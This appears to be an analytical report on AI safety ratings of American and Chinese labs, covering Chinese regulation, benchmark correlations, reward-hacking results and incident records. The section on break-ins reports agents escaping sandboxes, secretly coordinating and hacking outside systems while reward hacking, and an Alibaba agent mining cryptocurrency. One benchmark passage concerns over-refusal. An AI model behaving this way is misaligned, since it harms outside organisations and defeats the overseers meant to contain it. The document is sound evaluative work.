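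In the same month Concordia reported that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi models. It also described how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. A model reward hacks when it finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Reward hacking was one of the main causes of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in a paper that developers can't patch reward hacking like an ordinary bug, because it results from training a model for a long time towards an imperfect goal.

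Technical papers contain information that someone looking only for safety frameworks would miss. Colville went through the papers of several Chinese laboratories and found descriptions of agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashed the company's own systems. None of the papers reported an agent that had broken out of a properly secured environment or harmed anyone else's systems, either because this has not happened or because the companies have not published it.

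DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and develops internal systems for managing risk. It may test as carefully as it claims, but SemiAnalysis doesn't count such statements because outsiders can't link them to a result for a particular model.

Some companies have also worked on safety standards. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation set up under a UN framework, released two standards for testing the security of AI applications and language models. Ant Group employees wrote most of the standard on language models, and Baidu, iFLYTEK and Tencent contributed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The standard on AI applications has five tests for "excessive agency", where a system does more than its users meant it to.

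### What the law requires before and after release

Chinese developers have to satisfy regulators before they can offer a chatbot or image generator to the public. The basis is a set of interim measures on generative AI from July 2023. Concordia AI described the procedure in its newsletter's review of 2024, relying partly on an explanation by a Chinese consulting company:

1. The company carries out a safety assessment, in which it tests the model on a bank of questions. The questions cover the risks in a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity.
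2. The company gives regulators access to the model before release so that they can verify its performance.
3. The provincial cyberspace authority and the national one must both approve the model before it can be registered.

Companies registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302. They submit the assessments behind these registrations to regulators rather than the public, so raters can't conclude that a Chinese company ran no tests just because it published none.

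But the assessments mostly cover different dangers from those in a safety framework. Kyle Chan argues in his September 2026 opinion article *China is scared of AI* that Chinese regulations generally target political and social risks, such as fake videos of leaders, "wrong" statements about Taiwan and emotional dependence on chatbots. If Northlight were a Chinese company, its chatbot would have to pass the question bank, but the registration rules would not require the company to test whether the model can break into computer networks. Because the duty begins when a company offers a service to the public, it also doesn't apply to models used only internally, and some of the worst cases in the American frameworks would begin with internal use.

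After release, developers have to label AI-generated content and follow limits on how humanlike a chatbot may be. Concordia covered the ban on AI partners for minors in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. According to Colville, measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. He notes that the United States has no general rule on public disclosure either, although OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily disclosed several incidents.

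Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, expects China to behave differently. On the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she suggested, based on the country's handling of COVID-19, that after a major incident it would close itself off instead of sharing what had happened. Her prediction rests on one precedent, but if she is right, an incident at a Chinese laboratory would be much less likely to reach the evidence sheets of the AI Safety Index than one at OpenAI.

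China's rules are starting to cover AI agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, said would be the first such standard in the world.

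No binding rule in China yet imposes duties that depend on how capable a model is, according to SemiAnalysis. For example, a developer whose model becomes able to help make a biological weapon has no specific legal duty to test for this or publish the result. TC260's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies sort incidents by type and severity but do not explicitly cover frontier risks, as Concordia pointed out in *AI Safety in China #23*. A general AI law might fill the gap. Concordia's 2024 edition described experts' unofficial drafts that would create special oversight of the most general models, and its newsletter was still reporting on experts' drafts in October 2026.

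### Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The official document that deals most directly with severe risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee published on 14 September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It is a national list of AI risks with recommended responses for developers, operators and users, not a safety framework of the kind that companies write.

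TC260 sorts the risks into three groups: those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and secondary effects on society, such as those on employment. The preface mentions signs that AI is beginning to improve itself, and warns that the speed and direction of development might go beyond what people can foresee and control. This warning is significant because Chinese leaders had seldom discussed loss of control in public. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes President Xi Jinping's speech there in July 2026 as containing his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but says it is unclear whether Chinese leaders mean the alignment problems that worry researchers elsewhere.

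TC260 lists several warning signs that would also fit an American framework: a model acquiring permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceiving its testers, hiding its abilities, or bypassing safety controls. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, an appendix on AI agents recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, asking a person to approve risky actions, and withdrawing the agent's access rights when it is retired.

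The list also contains risks that no American developer would put in a safety framework. According to OhmyNews, the list treats other countries' export controls, which can cut off the supply of chips, as a risk inherent in AI. It also covers information that threatens the state's ideological security. A Chinese company that followed the document closely would therefore spend part of its effort on risks that the AI Safety Index and SaferAI leave out.

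Version 1.0, from 2024, focused on inherent risks and risks from use. Version 2.0 added secondary effects a year later, and version 3.0 gives agents and robots their own categories. Version 3.0 also has an appendix on grading risks, which has five levels, according to OhmyNews. The grading is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a company's thresholds, but it is not mandatory. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the document guidance, not compulsory law. He added that regulators can use it as a yardstick when assessing companies, so companies have a reason to follow it.

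TC260 is developing more detailed standards. In *AI Safety in China #26*, Concordia reported on the committee's new AI safety working group and thought a revised plan for AI safety standards might be one of its first tasks. A separate TC260 report on agents proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. However, these mainly address near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

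State-backed testing has also broadened. In 2024, Concordia AI found that industry associations worked mainly on content and data security, not on frontier AI. It later reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, extended its AI Safety Benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies can register to have CAICT test their models, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. The tests are voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can choose not to take part.

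Some new projects do not target severe risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, which covers data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models invent.

### Concordia's access and its limits

Concordia works with Chinese laboratories and can bring together people who rarely meet. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it held a forum where more than 20 experts and policymakers discussed the risks of frontier AI and agents, according to Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI who warns of its dangers, Zhou Bowen, who leads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. Concordia also briefed Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum and several Western think tanks on its 2023 report.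 Few foreign researchers have comparable contacts in China or follow as many Chinese-language documents.

The same contacts give Concordia reasons to be careful. It needs the goodwill of companies and officials to keep its access, and independent organisations in China have few other sources of support. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", and that the Charity Law places charitable work under Communist Party leadership. It would therefore be risky for such an organisation to accuse a company of negligence, criticise political censorship or examine work for the military. Concordia left autonomous weapons out of the 2024 edition, saying it wanted to focus on non-military risks, but the omission also let it avoid a sensitive subject.

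The titles and subtitles of Concordia AI's newsletter posts between May and October 2026 fit this pattern. They name companies only for steps taken to address risk: Z.ai's staged release, Moonshot's limits on cyber offence, DeepSeek's work on reward hacking and ByteDance's new department. The bad news is about models in general, such as stagnating protection against loss of control. Headlines are a small sample, and some of the articles may criticise companies by name.

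Concordia does criticise policy and models. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a government white paper on arms control covered the risk from AI and chemicals but not other ways AI could help make weapons of mass destruction, or its misuse for cyberattacks. It also reported that a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority and found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. An organisation that only wanted to make China look good would have left these findings out. Concordia's reports are reliable on what Chinese institutions have published, but weaker evidence that a company has no serious problems.

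### Outside accounts

The Carnegie Endowment's researchers, who also work from Chinese-language sources, agree with Concordia on the general direction. In May 2024 Concordia wrote that the major powers' views were increasingly converging. Three months later, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Matt Sheehan (2024) found mounting evidence that China shared the concern about extreme risks. Sheehan gave more weight than Concordia to what was still unknown, including what China intended to do about these risks, and stressed that Chinese leaders were pushing hard to catch up with the United States.

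The two accounts differ more on the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. Concordia reported that its founders framed it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represents China in international discussions and that its exact relationship with the government is unclear. It also found that the association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Chinese developers therefore had no obvious counterpart to the American government's institute, which tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI.

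That was in June 2025. In October, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the association's resources as still limited, although one of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had used the British institute's evaluation software for its own tests.

Carnegie's agreement with Concordia is useful but not completely independent confirmation. Both organisations depend on many of the same published documents, and their researchers know each other's work. Singer and Ng, for example, both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Critics focused on the danger to the United States provide a better test because they have no reason to flatter the companies. *Red Lines* (2026), a June report on China's advanced AI and American national security, describes at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models and calls them a serious and growing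 threat.

Concordia and its critics disagree mainly about which people to watch, and less about facts. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Chan writes that Chinese political leaders and AI company founders don't warn of a threat to humanity because they think AI that could escape control is still a long way off. Both can be right, since Tse is talking about experts and Chan about the people who decide how much a company spends on safety and when it releases a model.

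## Whether higher-rated companies have safer models and fewer incidents

Ratings of company practice matter to the public mainly if companies with better practices also build safer models and have fewer accidents. Tests of model behavior partly support the ratings, mostly for the highest- and lowest-rated companies. Taken at face value, the incident record suggests that higher-rated companies have more incidents.

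### Four sets of safety benchmarks

For the Current Harms domain, the Future of Life Institute collected results from four sets of benchmarks. HELM Safety is Stanford's average of five tests. AIR-Bench 2024, also hosted by Stanford, has 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories taken from regulations and companies' own policies. Its score is the share of requests a model refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The Center for AI Safety averages six tests that measure, for example, how often a model lies under pressure and how much harm it does in text-based games. For this average, a lower score is better.

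| Company | Index score | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Parameters of best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | Closed |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | Open |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | Closed |
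| xAI | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | Open |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | Open |

Meta is missing because none of the four sets had results for its Muse Spark model.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The Index's overall ranking has a correlation of 0.66 with HELM Safety, 0.59 with AIR-Bench, 0.74 with TrustLLM and 0.79 with the Center for AI Safety's set. With only eight companies, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so only the last one clearly passes.

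The comparison is also partly circular, because the panel saw these benchmark results when it graded Current Harms. Recalculating the overall score from the printed letter grades without that domain lowers the correlation with AIR-Bench to about 0.4 and raises the correlation with the Center for AI Safety's set to about 0.86, so the result depends a lot on which benchmark one trusts.

Most of the agreement comes from the top and bottom of the table. Anthropic and OpenAI place third or higher on every set, counting ties, and Mistral is always last. In the middle, the Index is a poor guide to how models score. Google DeepMind has a C and xAI has an F, yet their models score the same on three of the four sets, and xAI's does clearly better on the fourth.

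Two of Google's figures are wrong or doubtful, but correcting them would not make the scores match the ranking. The HELM Safety average omits the BBQ test and would be 0.70 with it included. The AIR-Bench average is given as 0.77, but the four partial scores listed below it range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average cannot be lower than all its parts, so the true figure is probably at least 0.81. With both corrections, Google would be behind xAI on HELM Safety and ahead of it on AIR-Bench.

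Alibaba Cloud, with a D-, is the other large exception. It ranks first on HELM Safety and second on TrustLLM. However, its average on the Center for AI Safety's set looks better than it should because it has no result for one of the six tests, which measures how well AI agents resist manipulation. Z.ai scored 75.8 on that test, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored above 90. If Alibaba had matched Z.ai's score, its average would be 59.6, worse than Google's, instead of 56.3.

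Z.ai's first place on AIR-Bench may partly reflect excessive refusals. All the benchmark's requests are meant to be refused, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 got by far the lowest score, 0.46, on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks for unhelpfulness, so it probably refuses many harmless requests too. But it did well on honesty, with 15.8 on the test of lying under pressure, slightly better than Anthropic's 17.1 and far better than Google's 53.8.

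Benchmarks can miss the most important harms. xAI's Grok 4.3 did the least harm of any model in the text-based games, scoring 3.9 against 17.2 for the next best model, but xAI failed the Current Harms domain largely because of Grok's sexualised images, which none of these tests would have detected. One of the Index's reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the Institute treats benchmark results as a floor.

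### Repeated testing by Concordia AI and Gray Swan

The Index's benchmark results are a snapshot from May 2026. Concordia AI tests models repeatedly on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which was new in late 2025. The platform gives each model a separate Risk Index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. A higher score means a more dangerous model.

An early report from the platform, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest index reached by any model rose over one year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. These figures track the highest index reached to date, which can never fall, so they describe the worst models rather than the typical one.

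The same report broke the results down by family of models. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes, followed by declines in cyber risk. This fits the Index's ranking, which puts Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of the Chinese companies. The agreement is useful evidence because a Chinese organisation has no obvious reason to favour American companies. GPT and Claude were also among the most capable models available, so a lack of ability can't explain their low indices. Better safeguards are probably the reason.

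Concordia AI summarised its first-quarter report, published on 29 May 2026, by saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold", compared with 17 to 50 per cent in the earlier report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. New models may be much more dangerous, but if version 2.0 changed how Concordia calculates the index, part of the rise comes from that change. Scoring the older models with version 2.0 as well would make the rise much easier to interpret.

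Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more kinds of behaviour, with reports on 78 models across nine risk areas. Gray Swan classes four of these areas as catastrophic: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, whereas questions from older public benchmarks may have ended up in a model's training data.

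Its newest results on reward hacking come from 25 scenarios:

| Model | Date of report | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 18.6% |

OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind here, as it is in the Index. But Google's two models differ from each other more than the better one differs from OpenAI's, so a buyer would learn more from a model's own results than from the company's grade.

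In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, attackers got past the safeguards of every model tested, though some models held up much better than others. iAfrica reported that open-weight models did worst across the whole tracker.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to several of the companies it tests. When Gray Swan (2026) announced a $40 million investment in May, it named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers and said that 11 recent system cards cited its work. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December also includes a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, so a rated company may have helped make it. Gray Swan shows no sign of being lenient with its partner Nvidia, whose model came last in the November competition.

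### China's official coding tests

CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models in July 2025. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI, the tests covered both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

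These companies are all in the Index, so the results could have been a good check on its grades. However, CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, as ChinAI pointed out. The totals show only that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were a medium or high risk, since just four models overall were rated better. That is less favourable than Alibaba's first place on HELM Safety, but the two results concern different models and are almost a year apart.

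Some of CAICT's other findings concern things that American raters don't count as safety. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of "content security risk". CAICT acknowledges that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. A model that does well in a Chinese test may therefore not do well in Gray Swan's. CAICT scheduled another round of tests for June and July 2026, and would help outsiders most by naming the models that do badly.

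### The models that broke into outside systems

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an incident at OpenAI, which was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails and was running them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut them off from the internet. The models looked for a way to cheat on one test, got out of the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. They also hacked other companies, and had been loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

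*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack. METR's investigation, published later that month, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. No one had told them to do it, and the accounts differ on their motive. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the models wanted to steal the answers, while METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored.

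Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, beginning as early as April. One of the models tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7, the model on which the Index's panel had graded Anthropic, as one of those involved.

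Google and Meta also acknowledged in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems without permission, so the four companies that have acknowledged break-ins are the four with the highest scores in the Index. The five companies that scored below 0.9 have acknowledged none. If acknowledged incidents were a fair measure of safety, the Index would rank the companies almost in reverse order of safety.

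### Why looking for incidents makes a company look worse

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on more than how many there were:

*Reported incidents = actual incidents × share the company detects × share it discloses*

Suppose that Northlight, the invented company, has four incidents in a year. It monitors its models closely, finds three of the incidents and publishes all three. Southmere, an invented rival, has ten incidents but monitors its models poorly, finds two and publishes one. Judged by published incidents, Southmere looks three times as safe as Northlight, although it had two and a half times as many incidents.

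In the real cases, a company's record depended heavily on detection. Anthropic's break-ins went undiscovered for up to three months, until the company decided to look. If it hadn't looked, its record would have been as clean as Mistral's. OpenAI deserves less credit for openness, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward. Incidents that victims detect are a fairer basis for comparison because they don't depend on the company's willingness to search. But there are too few of them to rank companies, and a victim often can't tell which model attacked it.

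A second bias arises because safety tests can themselves cause incidents. The models that attacked Hugging Face had no guardrails because OpenAI was testing what they could do at their most dangerous. The panel rewards this kind of testing in the Risk Assessment domain. A company that runs no such tests can't have a model escape from one, but it may unknowingly release a dangerous model, and the harm would come later and probably be harder to trace.

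Incident counts also depend on scale. The top-rated companies have the most capable models and probably run far more agents internally than Mistral does. The obvious way to correct for this would be to compare incidents per hour, but nobody can calculate that rate because none of these companies publishes how many hours its agents run.

The leading companies' monitoring was still inadequate. OpenAI took days to notice that its models were loose, and Anthropic took months. The incidents also suggest that the weaknesses the Index's reviewers pointed out are more useful for forecasting than its ranking. Before the July disclosures, the panel had graded internal monitoring as part of the Existential Safety domain, where no company scored above a D+. The Future of Life Institute had also written that the risks of using models inside companies "remain under-examined". The break-ins happened at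 the best-rated companies during internal tests, where this criticism would lead one to expect trouble.

### Comparable records for Chinese companies and Mistral

Alibaba's researchers reported the closest equivalent in their paper on the ROME agent. During a routine training run, the agent began probing internal networks without instruction, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall, rather than the research team, caught it. As far as is known, ROME did not break into anyone else's systems, so the case is less serious than OpenAI's. But ROME is a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters, which suggests that this problem isn't limited to frontier models.

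Alibaba did what Anthropic did, on a smaller scale, and the Index's reviewers credited it with handling the incident properly. Other Chinese companies that noticed this would have a small reason to publish their own cases.

The Institute's incident sheet has no comparable entry for the other two Chinese companies. Its entry for Z.ai is a complaint by a Chinese government cybersecurity centre that the company's chatbot app collected more personal information than users had authorised. The entry for DeepSeek includes the database that it left open on the internet. DeepSeek had no security contact, so researchers at the security firm Wiz resorted to mass emails and guessed LinkedIn profiles to report the problem. DeepSeek never replied, but someone secured the database within about half an hour.

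Mistral's only entry is the theft by hackers of 450 of its source code repositories. Mistral confirmed a breach and said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The theft is evidence about how well Mistral protects its systems, but not about how its models behave.

The sheet also seems to list another company's survey answers under Alibaba. Alibaba's entry includes detailed survey answers about emergency drills, a round-the-clock duty roster and the ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours, but Alibaba did not return the Institute's survey. Z.ai did, and the Institute praises its "incident-response infrastructure" elsewhere in the report, so the answers may be Z.ai's. If so, reviewers may have credited Alibaba for Z.ai's preparations.

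China's reporting duty doesn't require public disclosure, so the government could know of a case like Anthropic's that the public doesn't. The lack of public reports of break-ins by Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral is therefore very weak evidence that none happened.

### Open weights as a separate cause

The three companies that publish the weights of their best models all have low grades, so it is easy to confuse the effect of poor safety practices with the effect of publishing weights.

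As a group, the open-weight models score lower than the five closed models on all four benchmarks, averaging 0.76 against 0.93 on HELM Safety. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't change how the unmodified model answers a question, so the gap must have another cause, such as less safety training, smaller budgets, or the extra filters that a company can put around a model it runs on its own servers.

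Comparing only the three open-weight companies controls for whether weights are open. The Index ranks Z.ai highest of the three, then DeepSeek, then Mistral, and all four benchmark sets give the same order. This is the best evidence in the table that ratings track behaviour, although it covers only three companies, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are almost tied on two of the sets. Ratings and benchmarks agree much less for the five closed models, mainly because of Alibaba and xAI.

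Open weights do change the risk after release, because none of the three companies has safeguards that resist tampering, according to the Future of Life Institute. A benchmark of the original model doesn't show how a modified copy would behave, so it makes open-weight models look safer than they are in the hands of a determined attacker. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* think China's embrace of these models is closing the capability gap with the United States. As the gap closes, the developers can rely less on their models being too weak to do much damage.

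Incidents involving open-weight models are also harder for developers to detect. Anthropic discovered the state-backed espionage campaign of 2025 because the attackers used Claude through accounts it could monitor. If they had downloaded a model from Z.ai or Mistral and run it on their own computers, the developer would have had no records to search and could honestly have reported no incidents.

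This also applies to some of the higher-rated companies' work. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba keep their best models closed but release the parameters of less powerful ones, and the Index's benchmark scores cover only the closed ones. Alibaba's 0.98 on HELM Safety, for example, is for a model that nobody outside the company can modify, while many developers use the open Qwen models.

Companies that release both open and closed models would allow a better test. Gray Swan already labels its model reports by whether the weights are closed, so it could compare OpenAI's open and closed models on the same questions, and do the same for Google and Alibaba. If a company's open models did much worse than its closed ones, part of the low ranking of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral would come from how they distribute their models. If they did about equally well, those three companies' safety work would be the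 more likely explanation.

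## How missing information affects the grades

The AI Safety Index gave Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai an F for Risk Assessment, mainly because they publish almost nothing about testing their models for dangerous capabilities. An outsider can't tell whether they ran no tests or ran them and kept the results private. Their grades therefore depend partly on how a rater treats missing information.

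### Absent, unknown or whatever the law requires

When a company doesn't disclose a practice, a rater can treat the practice as absent, treat it as unknown, or assume the company does what the law requires. Suppose Northlight, the invented company, scores 2.0 in five of the Index's six domains and has published nothing relevant to the sixth.

- **Absent:** Northlight gets an F in the sixth domain, and its overall score is (5 × 2.0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 1.67.
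- **Unknown:** The rater leaves the sixth domain out, and the overall score is 2.0.
- **Legal minimum:** The rater assumes that Northlight does the basic testing its country requires. If that is worth a D, the overall score is (5 × 2.0 + 1.0) ÷ 6 = 1.83.

Northlight behaves the same way in all three cases, yet its score varies by 0.33, about half the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

SaferAI treats a practice as absent and scores it 0 if a company's published framework doesn't mention it, but gives no score to a company that hasn't published a framework. SemiAnalysis treated missing test results for Chinese models as unknown. Concordia AI and Gray Swan don't have to decide how to treat missing information, because Concordia AI's reports give no grades and Gray Swan runs its own tests.

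The AI Safety Index has no single rule for missing information. Its Risk Assessment scale reserves the F for companies with no credible assessment, and reviewers gave that grade to all four companies that had published no test results, in effect treating an unpublished assessment as no assessment. But the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets also summarize Chinese law, and a reviewer could use that summary to assume that a company at least obeys the law.

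That assumption wouldn't have helped the Chinese companies in Risk Assessment, because no national rule or standard in force in China explicitly covers frontier risks. A Shenzhen regulation requires companies to assess high-risk applications in advance, but it doesn't apply to the three companies' models, which come from Beijing and Zhejiang. A draft Shanghai standard lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the high-risk capabilities of large models, but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks.

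The assumption matters more for watermarks and privacy. China has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and on personal data, and companies that break its AI and data rules risk fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. A reviewer could therefore reasonably presume that Alibaba labels its models' output, even without a document that describes how. The Institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, which suggests that some reviewers reasoned this way.

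In Governance and Accountability, the reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and some found "not much to evaluate" at these companies. All three received an F, but some reviewers may not have treated missing information as grounds for an F. If two of four reviewers gave a D and the other two an F, the average would be 0.5, which the Institute would still publish as an F.

Alibaba Cloud received a D- in the same domain even though it had retaliated against a whistleblower. That grade is hard to explain if the panel treated missing information as neutral, unless Alibaba had also published something to its credit.

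### Blank entries

For the Risk Assessment domain, the Institute's staff looked for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model secretly working against its developer's wishes) and manipulation. They found evidence of tests in all five areas for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in four for OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and in none for the other four companies.

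Missing information can mean different things. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, every entry is "Not Mentioned". The entry for Z.ai records that the company released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but gives no details of those evaluations. If that is correct, Z.ai ran some tests, so its practice is better described as "unknown" than "absent".

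Reviewers also treated the same missing information differently across companies. The manipulation entry is "Not Mentioned" for both OpenAI and Meta, but the Institute's summary mentions the omission only for Meta, and two reviewers credited OpenAI with the broadest coverage of risks. OpenAI's extensive testing in other areas may have made the gap easier to overlook.

Only Anthropic's documents directly support the Institute's statement that no company ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model. They describe the tests of Claude Opus 4.7 as limited to experts' attempts to misuse the model, long tasks, and tests of knowledge and skill, whereas Anthropic had run two uplift trials on the previous model, Opus 4.6. For the other companies, the sheet shows only that their documents don't mention such a trial, so it would be more accurate to say that no company reported one on its flagship model.

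The Index leaves out some practices. Companies rarely disclose how they protect their models' parameters from theft, so the Institute looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. But a company could test its model's hacking skills thoroughly and still store the parameters carelessly. The indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations also covers only models released to outsiders, because companies say too little about the models they use internally.

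An index that leaves out a practice treats every company as equal on it. SaferAI's scores for promised security against theft range from 0 to 74 per cent, so the companies' promises differ a lot, but the Index gives no credit for the difference. The omission matters most for companies that keep their best models closed, since those that publish their parameters, such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have less that could be stolen.

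The Institute cannot verify what companies tell it, which creates a bias in the other direction. The Index penalises silence more reliably than exaggeration. If Northlight falsely claims that its filter blocks 95 per cent of attack requests, the panel has to accept the figure unless a journalist or whistleblower contradicts it, while a rival that says nothing gets no credit.

### What a survey answer can reveal

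Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Institute's 2026 survey. The five companies that answered are the top five in the Index, although Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba by only 0.01. Those five scored 1.83 on average, compared with 0.58 for the companies that didn't answer. Answers give reviewers more to credit, but companies that care about safety may also be more willing to answer, so this gap doesn't show how much answering itself raises a grade.

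Sixteen of the survey's questions, the largest group, are about whistleblowing. Google DeepMind and Meta have not published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers could still assess their arrangements because the companies had shared details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Google DeepMind received a C- for Governance and Accountability and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no published policy and did not answer the questions, each received an F.

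A company's survey answers can also change how a reader interprets its public documents. In its evidence on GPT-5.5, the Institute lists several outside testers from OpenAI's system card: the American and British government institutes, SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In the survey, OpenAI named only the two government institutes and METR as testers without financial ties to it. This suggests that SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research have such ties, perhaps only because OpenAI pays them for the testing. Their findings could still be right, but a reader may want stronger confirmation of Apollo Research's conclusion that GPT-5.5 poses no substantially greater risk from scheming than earlier models.

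Z.ai returned the survey but still received an F for Governance and Accountability. The Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the company, although the survey gave Z.ai 16 questions in which to describe one. Z.ai either left those questions blank or gave answers that did not convince the reviewers. Its F is therefore better supported than those of DeepSeek and Mistral, about which the panel had much less evidence.

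Failing to answer one rater is also weak evidence that a company is secretive in general, because companies choose which raters to deal with. Anthropic, for example, answered the Institute's survey but did not prepare a report for Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index.

### How high the silent companies could score

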